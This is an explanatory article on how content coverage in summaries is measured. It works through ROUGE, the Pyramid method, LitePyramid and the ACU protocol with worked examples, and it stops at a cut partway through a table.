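# Measuring content coverage in summaries trained against automatic rewards

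## What ROUGE counts and what coverage means

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main information. Extractive summarizers copy sentences or passages from the source, while abstractive ones write new sentences, as language models usually do. Checking summaries by hand takes time and money, so most research papers on summarization report only automatic scores, as Bhandari, Gour and colleagues observed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020). ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Lin presented in *ROUGE* (2004), is by far the most popular of these scores. It counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same text.

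Researchers later began using such scores as rewards, the numbers that training tries to raise. But a summarizer can raise its reward in ways that don't help a reader. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) points out that summaries with high ROUGE scores often get low ratings from people. To tell whether a higher reward reflects a better summary, we need to separately measure coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary contains.

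### The texts

Two collections of English text recur in the experiments. One is the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which consists of news articles and their bullet-point highlights from the two news sites. The bullets were first used as a reading test in which a program had to fill in a missing name. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) put each story's bullets back in their original order and treated them as a summary of several sentences. Their version had numbered placeholders in place of names. See, Liu and Manning (2017) kept the names in *Get To The Point*. Their training set has 287,226 articles with summaries, their validation set has 13,368 and their test set has 11,490. The articles average 781 tokens (words, punctuation marks and, in newer models, pieces of words) and the summaries 56. Each article has exactly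 one reference. *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced a larger news dataset, warns that research groups use different forms of CNN/Daily Mail, with or without names and sometimes with only the Daily Mail half, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

The other collection comes from the discussion site Reddit, where people who write long posts often add a summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The research group Webis (2017) gathered about 4 million pairs of posts and summaries from 2006 to 2016. Most later work uses a much smaller selection from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team kept only posts from subreddits (topic forums) that a general reader can follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. They did not train on CNN/Daily Mail because simple copying does so well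 on it; their own labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights.

### Coverage and its neighbors

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. For coverage, a 7 means the summary has all the important information a reader needs to understand the situation in the post. A 4 means at least one important piece is missing, and a 1 means nothing in the summary is relevant. The researchers also told labelers that a summary with good coverage should match the purpose of the post, for example by asking for advice if the poster did. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) repeats these definitions nearly word for word in its evaluation prompt.

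Readability, which Stiennon and colleagues call coherence, is separate from coverage. A labeler can rate it without seeing the source. A clear, well-formed paragraph about the wrong event would be fully coherent but cover none of the source's content.

People easily confuse faithfulness with coverage. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Stiennon and colleagues call this accuracy, and their rubric caps the accuracy score at 5 for any unsupported statement, however small. Omissions reduce a summary's coverage, while unsupported additions and distortions make it less faithful. A summary consisting of one true but trivial sentence is therefore entirely faithful but covers almost nothing, and one that mentions every important event but invents a detail about each has good coverage but is unfaithful.

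Copying out the whole source gives full coverage, so coverage is meaningful only under a limit on length. Bhandari and colleagues include that limit in their description of a good summary, which should contain as much relevant content as possible within the acceptable length. But summaries can still grow within a limit. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences learned to write longer summaries even within the 48-token cap, and length differences explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI paper, addresses the problem by changing the definition of coverage. Its labelers had to check both that the summary omits nothing more important than what it includes and that everything in it is important. Padding therefore lowers coverage, which it did not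 do under the 2020 definition.

A post from the Reddit data shows why coverage is hard to measure. A 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago, and they will cycle to the beach tomorrow. The weather rules out swimming, he is nervous, and he wonders what to bring. His own summary mentions the first date, the beach, his earlier three-year relationship and the request for advice. The summary from a model with ordinary supervised training included the recent meeting and the beach, but not that this is a first date. The summary from a model trained on human preferences included the first date, the bicycles and the nerves, but not how the two had met. Omitting the first date surely reduces coverage, while omitting the bicycles probably does not, though two careful readers could disagree and the rubric has no procedure for settling the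 disagreement. Most of the work on measuring coverage is finding such a procedure.

Papers use different terms for content coverage. Böhm and colleagues write about informative summaries, while *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) refers to content quality, which it checks against experts' ratings of relevance. See and colleagues use "coverage" in an unrelated technical sense, for a running total of how much attention the network has given each source word. They use this total to stop the model from repeating itself, but a model with this mechanism can still miss an article's main point.

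### How ROUGE works

ROUGE-N compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words: single words for ROUGE-1, pairs for ROUGE-2. Write $c_{\text{ref}}(g)$ and $c_{\text{cand}}(g)$ for the number of times an n-gram $g$ occurs in the reference and in the candidate summary. The number of matches is

$$M_n = \sum_g \min\big(c_{\text{ref}}(g),\, c_{\text{cand}}(g)\big).$$

The minimum prevents a candidate from earning credit by repeating one word. Recall divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference, precision by the number in the candidate, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

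$$R_n = \frac{M_n}{\sum_g c_{\text{ref}}(g)}, \qquad P_n = \frac{M_n}{\sum_g c_{\text{cand}}(g)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}.$$

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If its length is $L$, recall is $L$ divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is $L$ divided by the number of words in the candidate. F1 is calculated from precision and recall as before.

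Like coverage, recall measures how much content made it into the summary. But recall never falls when a summary gets longer, so Nallapati and colleagues switched to F1, which became the usual metric for CNN/Daily Mail.

This example has one reference, "the company fired the chief executive", and three candidates. A is "the chief executive fired the company". B is "the firm sacked its CEO". C adds seven words to the end of the reference: "the company fired the chief executive on Tuesday after a long board meeting".

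| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | Expresses the reference's fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (roles reversed) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | No |
| B (paraphrase) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | Yes |
| C (reference plus padding) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 | Yes |

Candidate A reverses the reference's meaning but uses the same six words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 1.0. It contains four of the reference's five word pairs ("the company", "fired the", "the chief" and "chief executive") and lacks only "company fired", so its ROUGE-2 score is 4/5. The longest common subsequence has three words, for instance "the chief executive", which gives a ROUGE-L score of 3/6, or 0.5. B shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1/6, its precision is 1/5 and its F1 is 2/11. C has a recall of 1.0 on all three scores. Its extra words lower its precision by the same amount whether they are useful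 news or invented.

ROUGE-L does the least badly on A because it partly accounts for word order across the whole sentence. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so ROUGE-2 scores them equally, while ROUGE-L gives the first 3/4 and the second 2/4. ROUGE-2 scores a fourth sentence, "the gunman police killed", above both. Lin's software can also strip word endings before matching, which would pair "kill" with "killed", and it can ignore very common words. Neither option helps candidate B, because stripping endings doesn't turn "sacked" into "fired" and ignoring common words would remove its only match.

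Six-word sentences exaggerate the problem. A fifty-word news summary that shares most of its names, numbers and verbs with the reference will usually share much of its content too, which is why ROUGE was useful. But this link between words and content depends on how people and systems write. The formula doesn't guarantee it, and training changes how the system writes, so the link may not hold after training.

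### With a reference and without one

ROUGE is reference-based, meaning that it compares a summary with a reference and doesn't use the source. A person can judge a summary the same way, by looking for the reference's facts in it. This makes the judge's task much easier, because the reference's writer has already decided what is important. But a summary then gets no credit for an important fact that the reference's writer left out. Lin states the objection in his slides: "Everyone has his/her own good summary." Using several references for each text reduces this problem, but CNN/Daily Mail has only one per text.

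In reference-free judgment, the judge, a person or a program, works from the source and the summary alone. The coverage rubric above works this way, as does the reward model of Böhm and colleagues, which takes only a document and a summary as input and can therefore score summaries of documents that have no reference. The judge has to decide what matters while judging, and two judges may decide differently without either noticing. Stiennon and colleagues use a common design in which they report how often people prefer a model's summary to the reference. This is also reference-free, even though a reference is involved, because people judge both summaries against the original post.

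### Training on a reward

In ordinary supervised training, the model receives a source text and its reference summary and is trained to make each next word of the reference more probable. See and colleagues trained their summarizer this way. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes a complete summary, a scoring function gives it a single score, and the training algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring summaries more likely and those behind low-scoring ones less likely. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model as the scoring function. This is a second network, which they trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. They also added a penalty that grows as the summarizer departs from its supervised starting point, partly to keep it from producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The basic procedure is the same when ROUGE replaces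 the reward model.

### Which agreement with people matters

Researchers test an automatic score by its correlation with human judgments, and there are two standard ways to compute one. Suppose $J$ systems each summarize the same $n$ documents. Let $m_{ij}$ be the metric's score for system $j$ on document $i$, let $h_{ij}$ be the human score, and let $K$ be a correlation coefficient, such as Pearson's (which measures linear agreement) or Spearman's (agreement in rank). In the form that Bhandari and colleagues give, the two are

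$$K_{\text{sys}} = K\big([\bar m_1, \dots, \bar m_J],\, [\bar h_1, \dots, \bar h_J]\big), \qquad K_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big([m_{i1}, \dots, m_{iJ}],\, [h_{i1}, \dots, h_{iJ}]\big),$$

where a bar marks a system's average over all documents. System-level correlation, $K_{\text{sys}}$, tells us how well the metric compares whole systems. Summary-level correlation, $K_{\text{sum}}$, tells us, as *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) explains, whether the metric can reliably compare different systems' summaries of the same document.

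System-level and summary-level correlations can differ widely. Suppose people compare two systems on ten documents and prefer the second system's summary every time. A metric scores the second system's summary higher on six documents and lower on four, always by the same margin. The second system therefore has the higher average score, and the system-level correlation is a perfect 1. With only two systems, the correlation on each document is either 1 or −1, so the summary-level correlation, which is the average over documents, is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2.

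In published results, ROUGE is also often better at ranking systems than at picking out the good summaries of one article. But Bhandari and colleagues found the reverse for most metrics on extractive output from CNN/Daily Mail. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that even ROUGE's system-level correlation is near zero when the systems differ by the small margins usual in practice. *References Matter* (2025) reports generally lower correlations on a dataset of language-model summaries than on one of older systems' output.

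The system-level figure may be enough for someone choosing between two finished systems, but training depends on the summary-level figure. The algorithm uses whether a summary scored higher or lower than others the model might have written for the same document, so a metric that is right only on average over documents can push training in the wrong direction on many of them. Random errors will partly cancel over a long run, but if a score favors copied phrases or extra length on every document, training will steadily push the model toward copying or length.

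Böhm and colleagues also distinguish a good evaluation metric from a good reward. A metric has to rank summaries of all qualities, perhaps across several kinds of text. A reward can be specific to one task, but it must separate the best summaries from the mediocre ones, because training is supposed to produce the best. They found that the summaries people rated highest had about the same ROUGE-2 scores as the rest.

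## The Pyramid method: weighting information by how many people include it

When several people summarize the same text, they choose different facts. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) describes a 1961 experiment in which six people each picked 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20. When the same people chose again later, they matched their own first choices 55% of the time. Comparing whole sentences exaggerates the disagreement, since different sentences can contain the same fact, but people also differ in the facts they choose. Hans van Halteren and Simone Teufel collected 50 short summaries of one 600-word text and found 256 distinct pieces of information in them, though a single summary had only 32 to 55.

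A score based on one reference therefore depends heavily on who wrote the reference. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly comparison of summarizers run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had this problem because its judges compared each new summary with one person's summary. Software split that person's summary into clauses, and the judges estimated, in steps of 20%, how much of each clause's meaning the new summary expressed. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau showed in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* that this procedure gave some human summaries scores as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries scores as high as 0.5.

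The Pyramid method uses the differences between writers as evidence of importance. A fact that four out of four writers include is probably more important than a fact that only one includes.

### Building a pyramid

Several people each summarize the same documents at the same length. An annotator then compares these reference summaries and looks for information they share. Each shared piece becomes a summary content unit (SCU), and its weight is the number of references that express it.

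Nenkova and Passonneau illustrate this with four references about the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Three report that two Libyans were "indicted" in 1991. The fourth reports that the United States and Britain "accused" two Libyans, but gives no date. All four include the fact that two Libyans were officially accused of the bombing, so this SCU has a weight of 4. The year of the indictment is a separate SCU with a weight of 3. The annotator treats "indicted" and "accused" as equivalent, while ROUGE would count them as different words.

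An SCU can be as short as a single word but no longer than a clause. The annotator writes a label for it and marks the words in each reference that express it. A reference counts only once toward an SCU's weight, even if it repeats the fact. The annotator splits information found in only one reference into clauses, each of which becomes an SCU with a weight of 1.

There is no formal definition of how much meaning one SCU should hold. An SCU's boundaries come from comparing the references, so adding a reference can change them. In a set about a financial crisis at Philippine Airlines, all four writers mentioned the airline's debt of over $2 billion, but only three said it couldn't make the payments. Passonneau and Nenkova therefore split this information into two SCUs, with weights of 4 and 3. Their finished list for this topic had 2 SCUs of weight 4, 6 of weight 3, 12 of weight 2 and 15 of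 weight 1. The method is named after the pyramid these SCUs form when stacked with the highest weights at the top.

### Scoring a new summary

To score a new summary, an annotator marks which of the pyramid's SCUs it expresses and adds up their weights. Call this total $D$. The score is $D$ divided by the highest total that a summary of a certain size could reach. If we sort all the SCU weights from largest to smallest as $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$, the highest total for $X$ units is

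$$\text{Best}(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{X} w_r.$$

The two versions of the score use different values of $X$:

$$P_{\text{original}} = \frac{D}{\text{Best}(X_{\text{new}})}, \qquad P_{\text{modified}} = \frac{D}{\text{Best}(\bar X_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $X_{\text{new}}$ is the number of content units in the new summary, including any that no reference contains. $\bar X_{\text{ref}}$ is the average number of SCUs in a reference. The published formula calculates Best one weight level at a time and gives the same result.

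Suppose four references yield one SCU with a weight of 4, two with a weight of 3, three with a weight of 2 and five with a weight of 1. The weights sum to 21. Each reference adds 1 to the weight of every SCU it expresses, so the average reference expresses 21/4 = 5.25 SCUs, which we round to 5. A new summary expresses four SCUs, with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, so $D$ is 8. The best four-SCU summary would have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, and the best five-SCU summary would have 14. The table adds three other summaries.

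| New summary | $D$ | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCUs with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| The same, plus two facts that no reference has | 8 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Only the SCU with a weight of 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| All eleven SCUs | 21 | 21/21 = 1.00 | 21/14 = 1.50 |

The original score behaves like precision. It falls when a summary includes minor facts in place of major ones, but a summary with a single well-chosen fact gets the maximum score. The modified score is closer to recall, and so to coverage, because a one-fact summary can't score well on it. But extra material never lowers it, so it needs a length limit, just as coverage does. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, acknowledge that the modified score can in theory exceed 1, but say this never happens in practice because even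 human writers include minor facts before they have covered all the major ones.

Either way, different summaries can be equally good. An ideal four-unit summary in the example needs only one of the three SCUs with a weight of 2, so there are three ideal summaries of that size. You can also ignore the weights and report the fraction of SCUs expressed, which is 4/11 here. Nenkova and colleagues mention this option but point out that it discards the evidence about importance.

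The weights can change scores substantially, as two summaries from the Philippine Airlines topic show. One system's summary opened with Christmas in the Philippines and went on to a union dispute, but didn't mention the airline's debt. Another system's summary covered the debt, the pilots' strike and the failed talks with an investor. The old DUC procedure gave the first summary 0.25 and the second 0.10. Passonneau and Nenkova's pyramid gave them 0.26 and 0.64, which matched the two researchers' own opinion that the second was more helpful.

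### How many references it takes

Nenkova and Passonneau tested the method's stability on three DUC topics. Each topic had about ten news articles and four existing 100-word summaries, and they had students write six more. They could then score any of a topic's ten summaries against any selection of the other nine. One summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 depending on which single summary was the reference.

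They then treated the scores from nine references as correct and differences below 0.06 as ties, and counted how often smaller pyramids gave a different result for a pair of summaries. In a separate test, they compared how smaller pyramids ranked five summaries with the rankings from nine references.

| References | Worse summary scored higher, among pairs that differ | Any error, including false ties and false differences | Average rank correlation with nine references |
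|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 35% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 3% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1% | 18% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 1.00 |

They concluded that four or five references are enough for summaries of this length. Some of the improvement comes from the test's design, though, because the smaller pyramids share references with the nine-reference pyramid and must agree with it more as they grow. The test also measures only whether the scores are stable, not whether readers would agree with them.

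Scoring against three references can still rank summaries badly wrong. When Nenkova and Passonneau scored each of the four original Philippine Airlines summaries against the other three, they got 0.76, 0.67, 0.59 and 0.43. Against nine references, the same summaries scored 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63, which reversed their order. The summary that dropped from first to last had three quarters of the top SCUs in the small pyramid, but only a third of the SCUs that at least six of the nine writers included. For example, it left out the airline's talks with Cathay Pacific, which few of the original writers mentioned but many of the later ones did.

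Teufel and van Halteren analyzed their own data and came to a very different conclusion, that stable results take 20 to 30 references. Nenkova and colleagues argue that the two studies set different standards. Teufel and van Halteren required an average rank correlation above 0.95, even when the scores were nearly tied. Suppose one set of references gives six systems scores from 0.69 down to 0.64, and another set gives them the same scores in reverse order. The rank correlation is −1, but the 0.06 rule treats all six systems as tied both times, so the result is the same.

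This seems a fair answer if the goal is to tell good summaries from clearly worse ones. But many of the summaries compared during training will be close in quality, so the stricter standard is probably more relevant there.

### Whether annotators agree

People have to use judgment both to find the SCUs in the references and then to mark which ones a new summary expresses.

To test the first kind, Passonneau and Nenkova independently built pyramids for the Philippine Airlines references. One found 33 SCUs and the other 37, and they later agreed on 35. Most of their differences were about whether to split a unit, and only two were conflicts over meaning. Their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), above the customary threshold of 0.67. The two pyramids gave scores within 0.03 of each other for three of the four summaries tested, and scores of 0.82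 and 0.74 for the fourth. But these two annotators had invented the method, so their results show what experts can achieve.

DUC 2005 tested the second kind of judgment under harder conditions. The annotators were volunteers, mostly from the competing teams, who had no training and little time. On six topics, two people marked the same 27 summaries. Nenkova and colleagues report alphas from 0.49 to 0.68 for the annotators' agreement on which SCUs the summaries contained. The resulting scores agreed better, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.95 for the modified score, partly because two annotators can find different SCUs that add up to the same weight.

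Two annotators' modified scores for the same summary differed by 0.056 on average, just under the 0.06 that the researchers consider the smallest meaningful difference. On the worst topic, the average difference was 0.10. One of that topic's annotators had been short of time and skipped a script meant to keep the marking consistent. Errors of this size matter less for a system's average over 20 topics, but they make a single annotator's score for one summary rather imprecise.

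### Use in DUC and TAC

DUC 2005 was the first evaluation to apply the method to many teams' systems. NIST chose 20 topics with 25 to 50 articles each, and the systems had to answer a question about each topic in 250 words. *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, by Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues, describes pyramids made from seven references, averaging 120 SCUs each. About 73 of these appeared in only one reference, and about two appeared in all seven. Two human writers averaged 0.54 and 0.49 on the original score, while the best of the 25 systems got 0.25.

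The team also computed modified scores, which ranked the systems in nearly the same order. They suggested using only the modified score in future, because annotators would then not have to divide the unmatched parts of a summary into units, a tedious task they had done very inconsistently. The 2005 paper calculates the average size of a reference by dividing the number of distinct SCUs by the number of references, which gives 17. Counting every SCU that each reference expresses, as in the worked example above, gives 32. Modified scores from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

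For 2006, the organizers reduced the references to four, kept only the modified score and wrote stricter guidelines. Sixteen systems did significantly better than a simple baseline, up from two the year before. In *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*, Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues attribute the improvement to better systems and better annotation, but add that the topics may have been easier. The average score was 0.36 for summaries about a Concorde crash and 0.07 for summaries about osteoarthritis treatments, so Pyramid scores are comparable only when the documents are the same.

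In 2008 the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) replaced DUC, and NIST's own assessors did the Pyramid scoring. They compared 58 systems on 96 sets of ten articles, with four 100-word references for each set. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak) reports average Pyramid scores of 0.65 for human writers and 0.23 for systems. Systems' Pyramid scores had a correlation of 0.95 with ratings of how well their summaries met the reader's request. NIST's evaluations used hand-made pyramids until 2011, according to *PyrEval* (Gao, Warner and Passonneau).

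Researchers who only wanted to rank the systems in these evaluations had little reason to build pyramids, because ROUGE gave similar results. The correlation between ROUGE-2 and the modified Pyramid score was 0.90 in 2005 and 0.95 in 2008. In 2005 the Pyramid score was also no better than ROUGE at predicting the ratings of NIST's judges.

But the agreement was much weaker among human writers. In the 2008 data, the correlation between the writers' average ROUGE-2 and Pyramid scores was 0.28. This number is very uncertain because there were only eight writers, but Nenkova and Passonneau had found something similar in 2004. When they ranked human summaries of the same topic by word overlap with the references, the average correlation with the nine-reference Pyramid ranking was between 0.12 and 0.35.

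This is probably because most systems of the time copied sentences from the articles and differed greatly in quality, so counting shared words was enough to rank them. People write in their own words and mostly include sensible content, so counting shared words is a poor guide to which of their summaries has more of the important facts. Today's language models also write their own sentences, so the results for human writers may be more relevant to them than the results for the old systems.

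### Errors, readability and importance

The Pyramid score measures only content selection. A false statement doesn't match any SCU, so it gets zero weight, as does a true but unimportant one. In the worked example, the two added facts lower the original score by the same amount whether they are true or invented, and they don't affect the modified score. Passonneau and Nenkova considered giving incorrect information a negative weight but decided against it, since the automatic summarizers of 2003 rarely produced any. A modern evaluation would need to check faithfulness separately.

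Readability also needs its own check. At TAC 2008, NIST included a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. It had the best readability rating of all the automatic systems, 3.33 out of 5, but its Pyramid score was 0.16, and only eight systems did worse. A summary could list every major fact in a confusing order and still get a perfect Pyramid score, because the order of the SCUs doesn't affect the score.

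Frequency also may not measure importance. Passonneau and Nenkova asked another group to write summaries after reading the first four, in some cases along with the source articles. Sometimes every new summary included a fact that only one of the original writers had mentioned, and the researchers suspected that its low weight had been an accident. Passonneau and colleagues noticed in 2006 that heavier SCUs tend to be more general. In the osteoarthritis pyramid, "Exercise helps arthritis" had the maximum weight of 4, while an SCU about knee surgery reducing pain had a weight of 1. A patient considering surgery might well rank the second above the first.

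### The cost of human annotation

The greatest practical obstacle is the amount of skilled work required. Every topic needs several references, which someone has to compare closely to build a pyramid. For DUC 2005, five people at Columbia University who already knew the method each built four pyramids and reviewed four others, and they settled the hard cases as a group. Annotators then had to make more than 3,000 decisions per topic, checking 27 summaries for about 120 SCUs.

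Many of these decisions depend on fine distinctions. One of NIST's examples, about the rescue of a trapped Russian submarine, has separate SCUs for the United States sending underwater vehicles (weight 2) and sending equipment (weight 1). An annotator who reads "American rescue gear" has to decide which SCU, if either, the phrase expresses.

TAC 2008 involved 5,952 summaries, including the references. Owczarzak (2009) writes in *DEPEVAL(summ)* that evaluating by hand on this scale is too slow and expensive for developers who want to test each change to a system. Manual evaluation is even less practical for reinforcement learning, which needs a new score for every summary the model writes during training. A more basic problem with the CNN/Daily Mail dataset is that it has only one reference per article, so every SCU would have a weight of 1 and the pyramid would have a single level.

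## Atomic content units: one reference and a yes-or-no check

Researchers had to adapt the Pyramid method to work without trained annotators or several references so that they could count content units on datasets like CNN/Daily Mail. They replaced the annotators first.

### LitePyramid

Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, redesigned the method for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Later papers call this version LitePyramid. For each reference, two workers each copy out eight short statements, editing them into full sentences if needed. Each statement should give one important fact, and the eight should come from different parts of the text. Software then removes overlong statements and duplicates within the same reference. This left about 13 statements per reference, or 51 per topic with four references.

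The researchers did not merge statements from different references that express the same fact, a task that is difficult even for experts. They sampled 32 statements for each topic and scored each summary by the fraction of these it expressed.

Sampling partly makes up for the missing weights, because facts extracted from more references still tend to count for more. Suppose workers extract a fact from all four references, so that 4 of the 51 statements express it. A random sample of 32 will contain 2.5 of those statements on average and will miss the fact entirely only 1.6% of the time. If workers extract a fact from only one reference, the sample will contain it 0.6 times on average and miss it 37% of the time. Workers choose only eight statements each, though, and may overlook something important before the sampling starts. Shapira and colleagues found topics where the 32 statements lacked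 important information, which lowered the systems' scores unfairly.

To score a summary, a worker reads it alongside 16 statements and decides whether a reader could infer each one from the summary. Five workers judge every statement. The researchers discard answers from workers who often disagree with the others, then take the majority answer and count ties as "not present".

The test covered 10 topics from DUC 2005 and 20 from DUC 2006. The system-level correlation with the experts' original Pyramid scores was 0.81 for 2005 and 0.74 for 2006. Experts' overall ratings of how well each summary met the reader's request correlated equally well with the Pyramid scores in 2005 (0.81) but less well in 2006 (0.60). Repeating the check on eight systems changed their scores by 10% on average, compared with 24% for crowd workers' overall ratings in an earlier study.

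Collecting the statements cost $4.80 per topic, and checking one summary cost $5.40, or $108 for a system's summaries of 20 topics. Using three workers per statement instead of five would cost less, but it lowered the correlations by 0.06 to 0.08.

### One reference per article

Without merging or weights, the procedure needs only one reference. Bhandari and colleagues adapted it in 2020 to compare 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, on 100 CNN/Daily Mail test articles. To include both easy and hard articles, they sorted the test set by the average score an automatic metric gave the systems' summaries, divided it into five equal groups and took four articles from each. They did this for each of five metrics to reach 100 articles.

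They also made the units smaller. A LitePyramid statement is a sentence with one fact, while each of their units mentions at most two or three people, places or other entities, so a summary can get credit for part of a reference sentence. They listed every fact in the reference instead of a sample. They wrote the units themselves because they thought this was too hard for crowd workers, with about 10.5 units per reference and never more than 16. Four crowd workers then checked each summary against the full list.

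One of their examples is a report of a football match between Bayern Munich and Porto. The table lists the 13 units from its reference, in paraphrase, with the workers' verdicts on a summary by BART, a language model.

| Content unit | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| Bayern beat Porto | Yes |
| The score was 6–1 | Yes |
| The win came in the Champions League | Yes |
| It came on a Tuesday | Yes |
| Pep Guardiola is Bayern's manager | No |
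| Bayern advanced in the competition | Yes |
| They are in the semi-finals | No |
| The aggregate score was 7–4 | No |
| Thomas Müller scored his 27th Champions League goal | Yes |
| This took him past Mario Gomez | No |
| He is now the competition's top German scorer | Yes |
| He led the celebrations afterwards | No |
| He did so with a megaphone | No |

The summary expresses 7 of the 13 units, so its score is 7/13, or 0.54. It also names the stadium, but this doesn't raise the score because the reference doesn't mention the stadium.

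Even these small units required judgment. The summary never states that Bayern advanced, so the workers apparently inferred it from the 6–1 win, although a team can win the second match of a two-match contest and still be eliminated. They were stricter about the celebrations. The summary describes Bayern's players celebrating with supporters but doesn't single out Müller, so it got no credit for either of the last two units.

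The workers' agreement was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, just below the customary threshold of 0.67. This somewhat overstates their agreement, because Bhandari and colleagues first removed the worker on each article who disagreed with the majority most often, which reduced the annotations from 10,000 to 7,742. Agreement was 0.72 for abstractive summaries and 0.57 for extractive ones.

### The ACU protocol

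In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) developed this approach into the atomic content unit (ACU) protocol and used it to build a large dataset called RoSE. They call coverage "salience". The protocol has two steps, writing the units and matching them to summaries.

An atomic fact is a piece of information so small that splitting it further would not make the yes-or-no judgment any clearer. An ACU is one atomic fact plus the minimum context needed to understand it. In the writing step, the annotator goes through the reference sentence by sentence. The first unit for each sentence gives the main information about the subject of its main clause. The annotator then writes a unit for each additional fact, repeating only as much of the main clause as that fact needs. Further rules cover quotations, unnecessary adjectives and badly written references.

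In one example, the reference reports that Arsenal's goalkeeper clattered into the Chelsea player Oscar inside the penalty box. The main unit is that David Ospina clattered Oscar. The other units are that Ospina plays for Arsenal, that he is a goalkeeper and that the clash happened inside the box. Ospina's name comes from the previous sentence of the reference, and including it lets a worker judge each unit separately.

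The researchers wrote all the units themselves, which took two to five minutes per reference and about 150 hours in total. They proofread each other's early work until they understood the rules the same way, and then one person handled each reference. The same units can be used to score any later system.

For the matching step, they hired crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. A worker sees the units, the new summary and the reference, which is there to explain the units, and marks each unit as present or absent. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ACUs and $\mathcal{A}_s$ is the subset that summary $s$ expresses, the score is

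$$f(s, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

### The length penalty

This score is a form of recall, so extra text can never lower it. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a normalized score, which reduces the credit of summaries longer than the reference $r$:

$$\tilde f_\alpha(s, \mathcal{A}, r) = e^{\min\left(0,\; \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)} f(s, \mathcal{A}).$$

Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are lengths in words, and a smaller constant $\alpha$ penalizes length more. The minimum keeps the multiplier at 1 for any summary no longer than its reference. The Bayern summary is slightly shorter than its reference, so its score would stay at 0.54.

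Suppose a 55-word reference has 11 ACUs and a 70-word summary expresses five of them. The plain score is 5/11, or 0.45. For CNN/Daily Mail, $\alpha$ is 2, so the exponent is (1 − 70/55)/2 = −0.136. The multiplier is $e^{-0.136}$, or 0.87, and the normalized score is 0.40.

At these settings, each word beyond the reference's length lowers the score by about 0.9%, but a longer summary can still score higher. If the same summary had stopped at 55 words with four units, its normalized score would have been 4/11, or 0.36, so the 15 extra words raised the score by adding one more fact from the reference. Once a summary is longer than the reference, words that add no such fact always lower its score.

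The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each dataset by trying different values until the normalized score no longer correlated with length. They settled on 2 for CNN/Daily Mail, 5 for XSum (news articles with one-sentence summaries) and 0.5 for SamSum (dialogues). With the same 70-word summary and 55-word reference, the multiplier would be 0.95 at XSum's setting and 0.58 at SamSum's, so normalized scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

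The length correction also works better for comparing summaries of the same article than for comparing systems. On a 100-article subset of CNN/Daily Mail, the correlation between normalized score and length was −0.007 among summaries of the same article, but −0.30 among the systems' averages. Because $\alpha$ depends on the summaries used to set it, it may not suit a new model that writes differently.

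### Scale and agreement

RoSE contains about 22,000 annotated summaries, based on about 50,000 judgments by individual workers. It covers 28 systems, 12 on CNN/Daily Mail and 8 on each of the other two datasets. Some models appear on more than one dataset.

| Data | Texts | Systems | ACUs | Summaries | Workers per summary |
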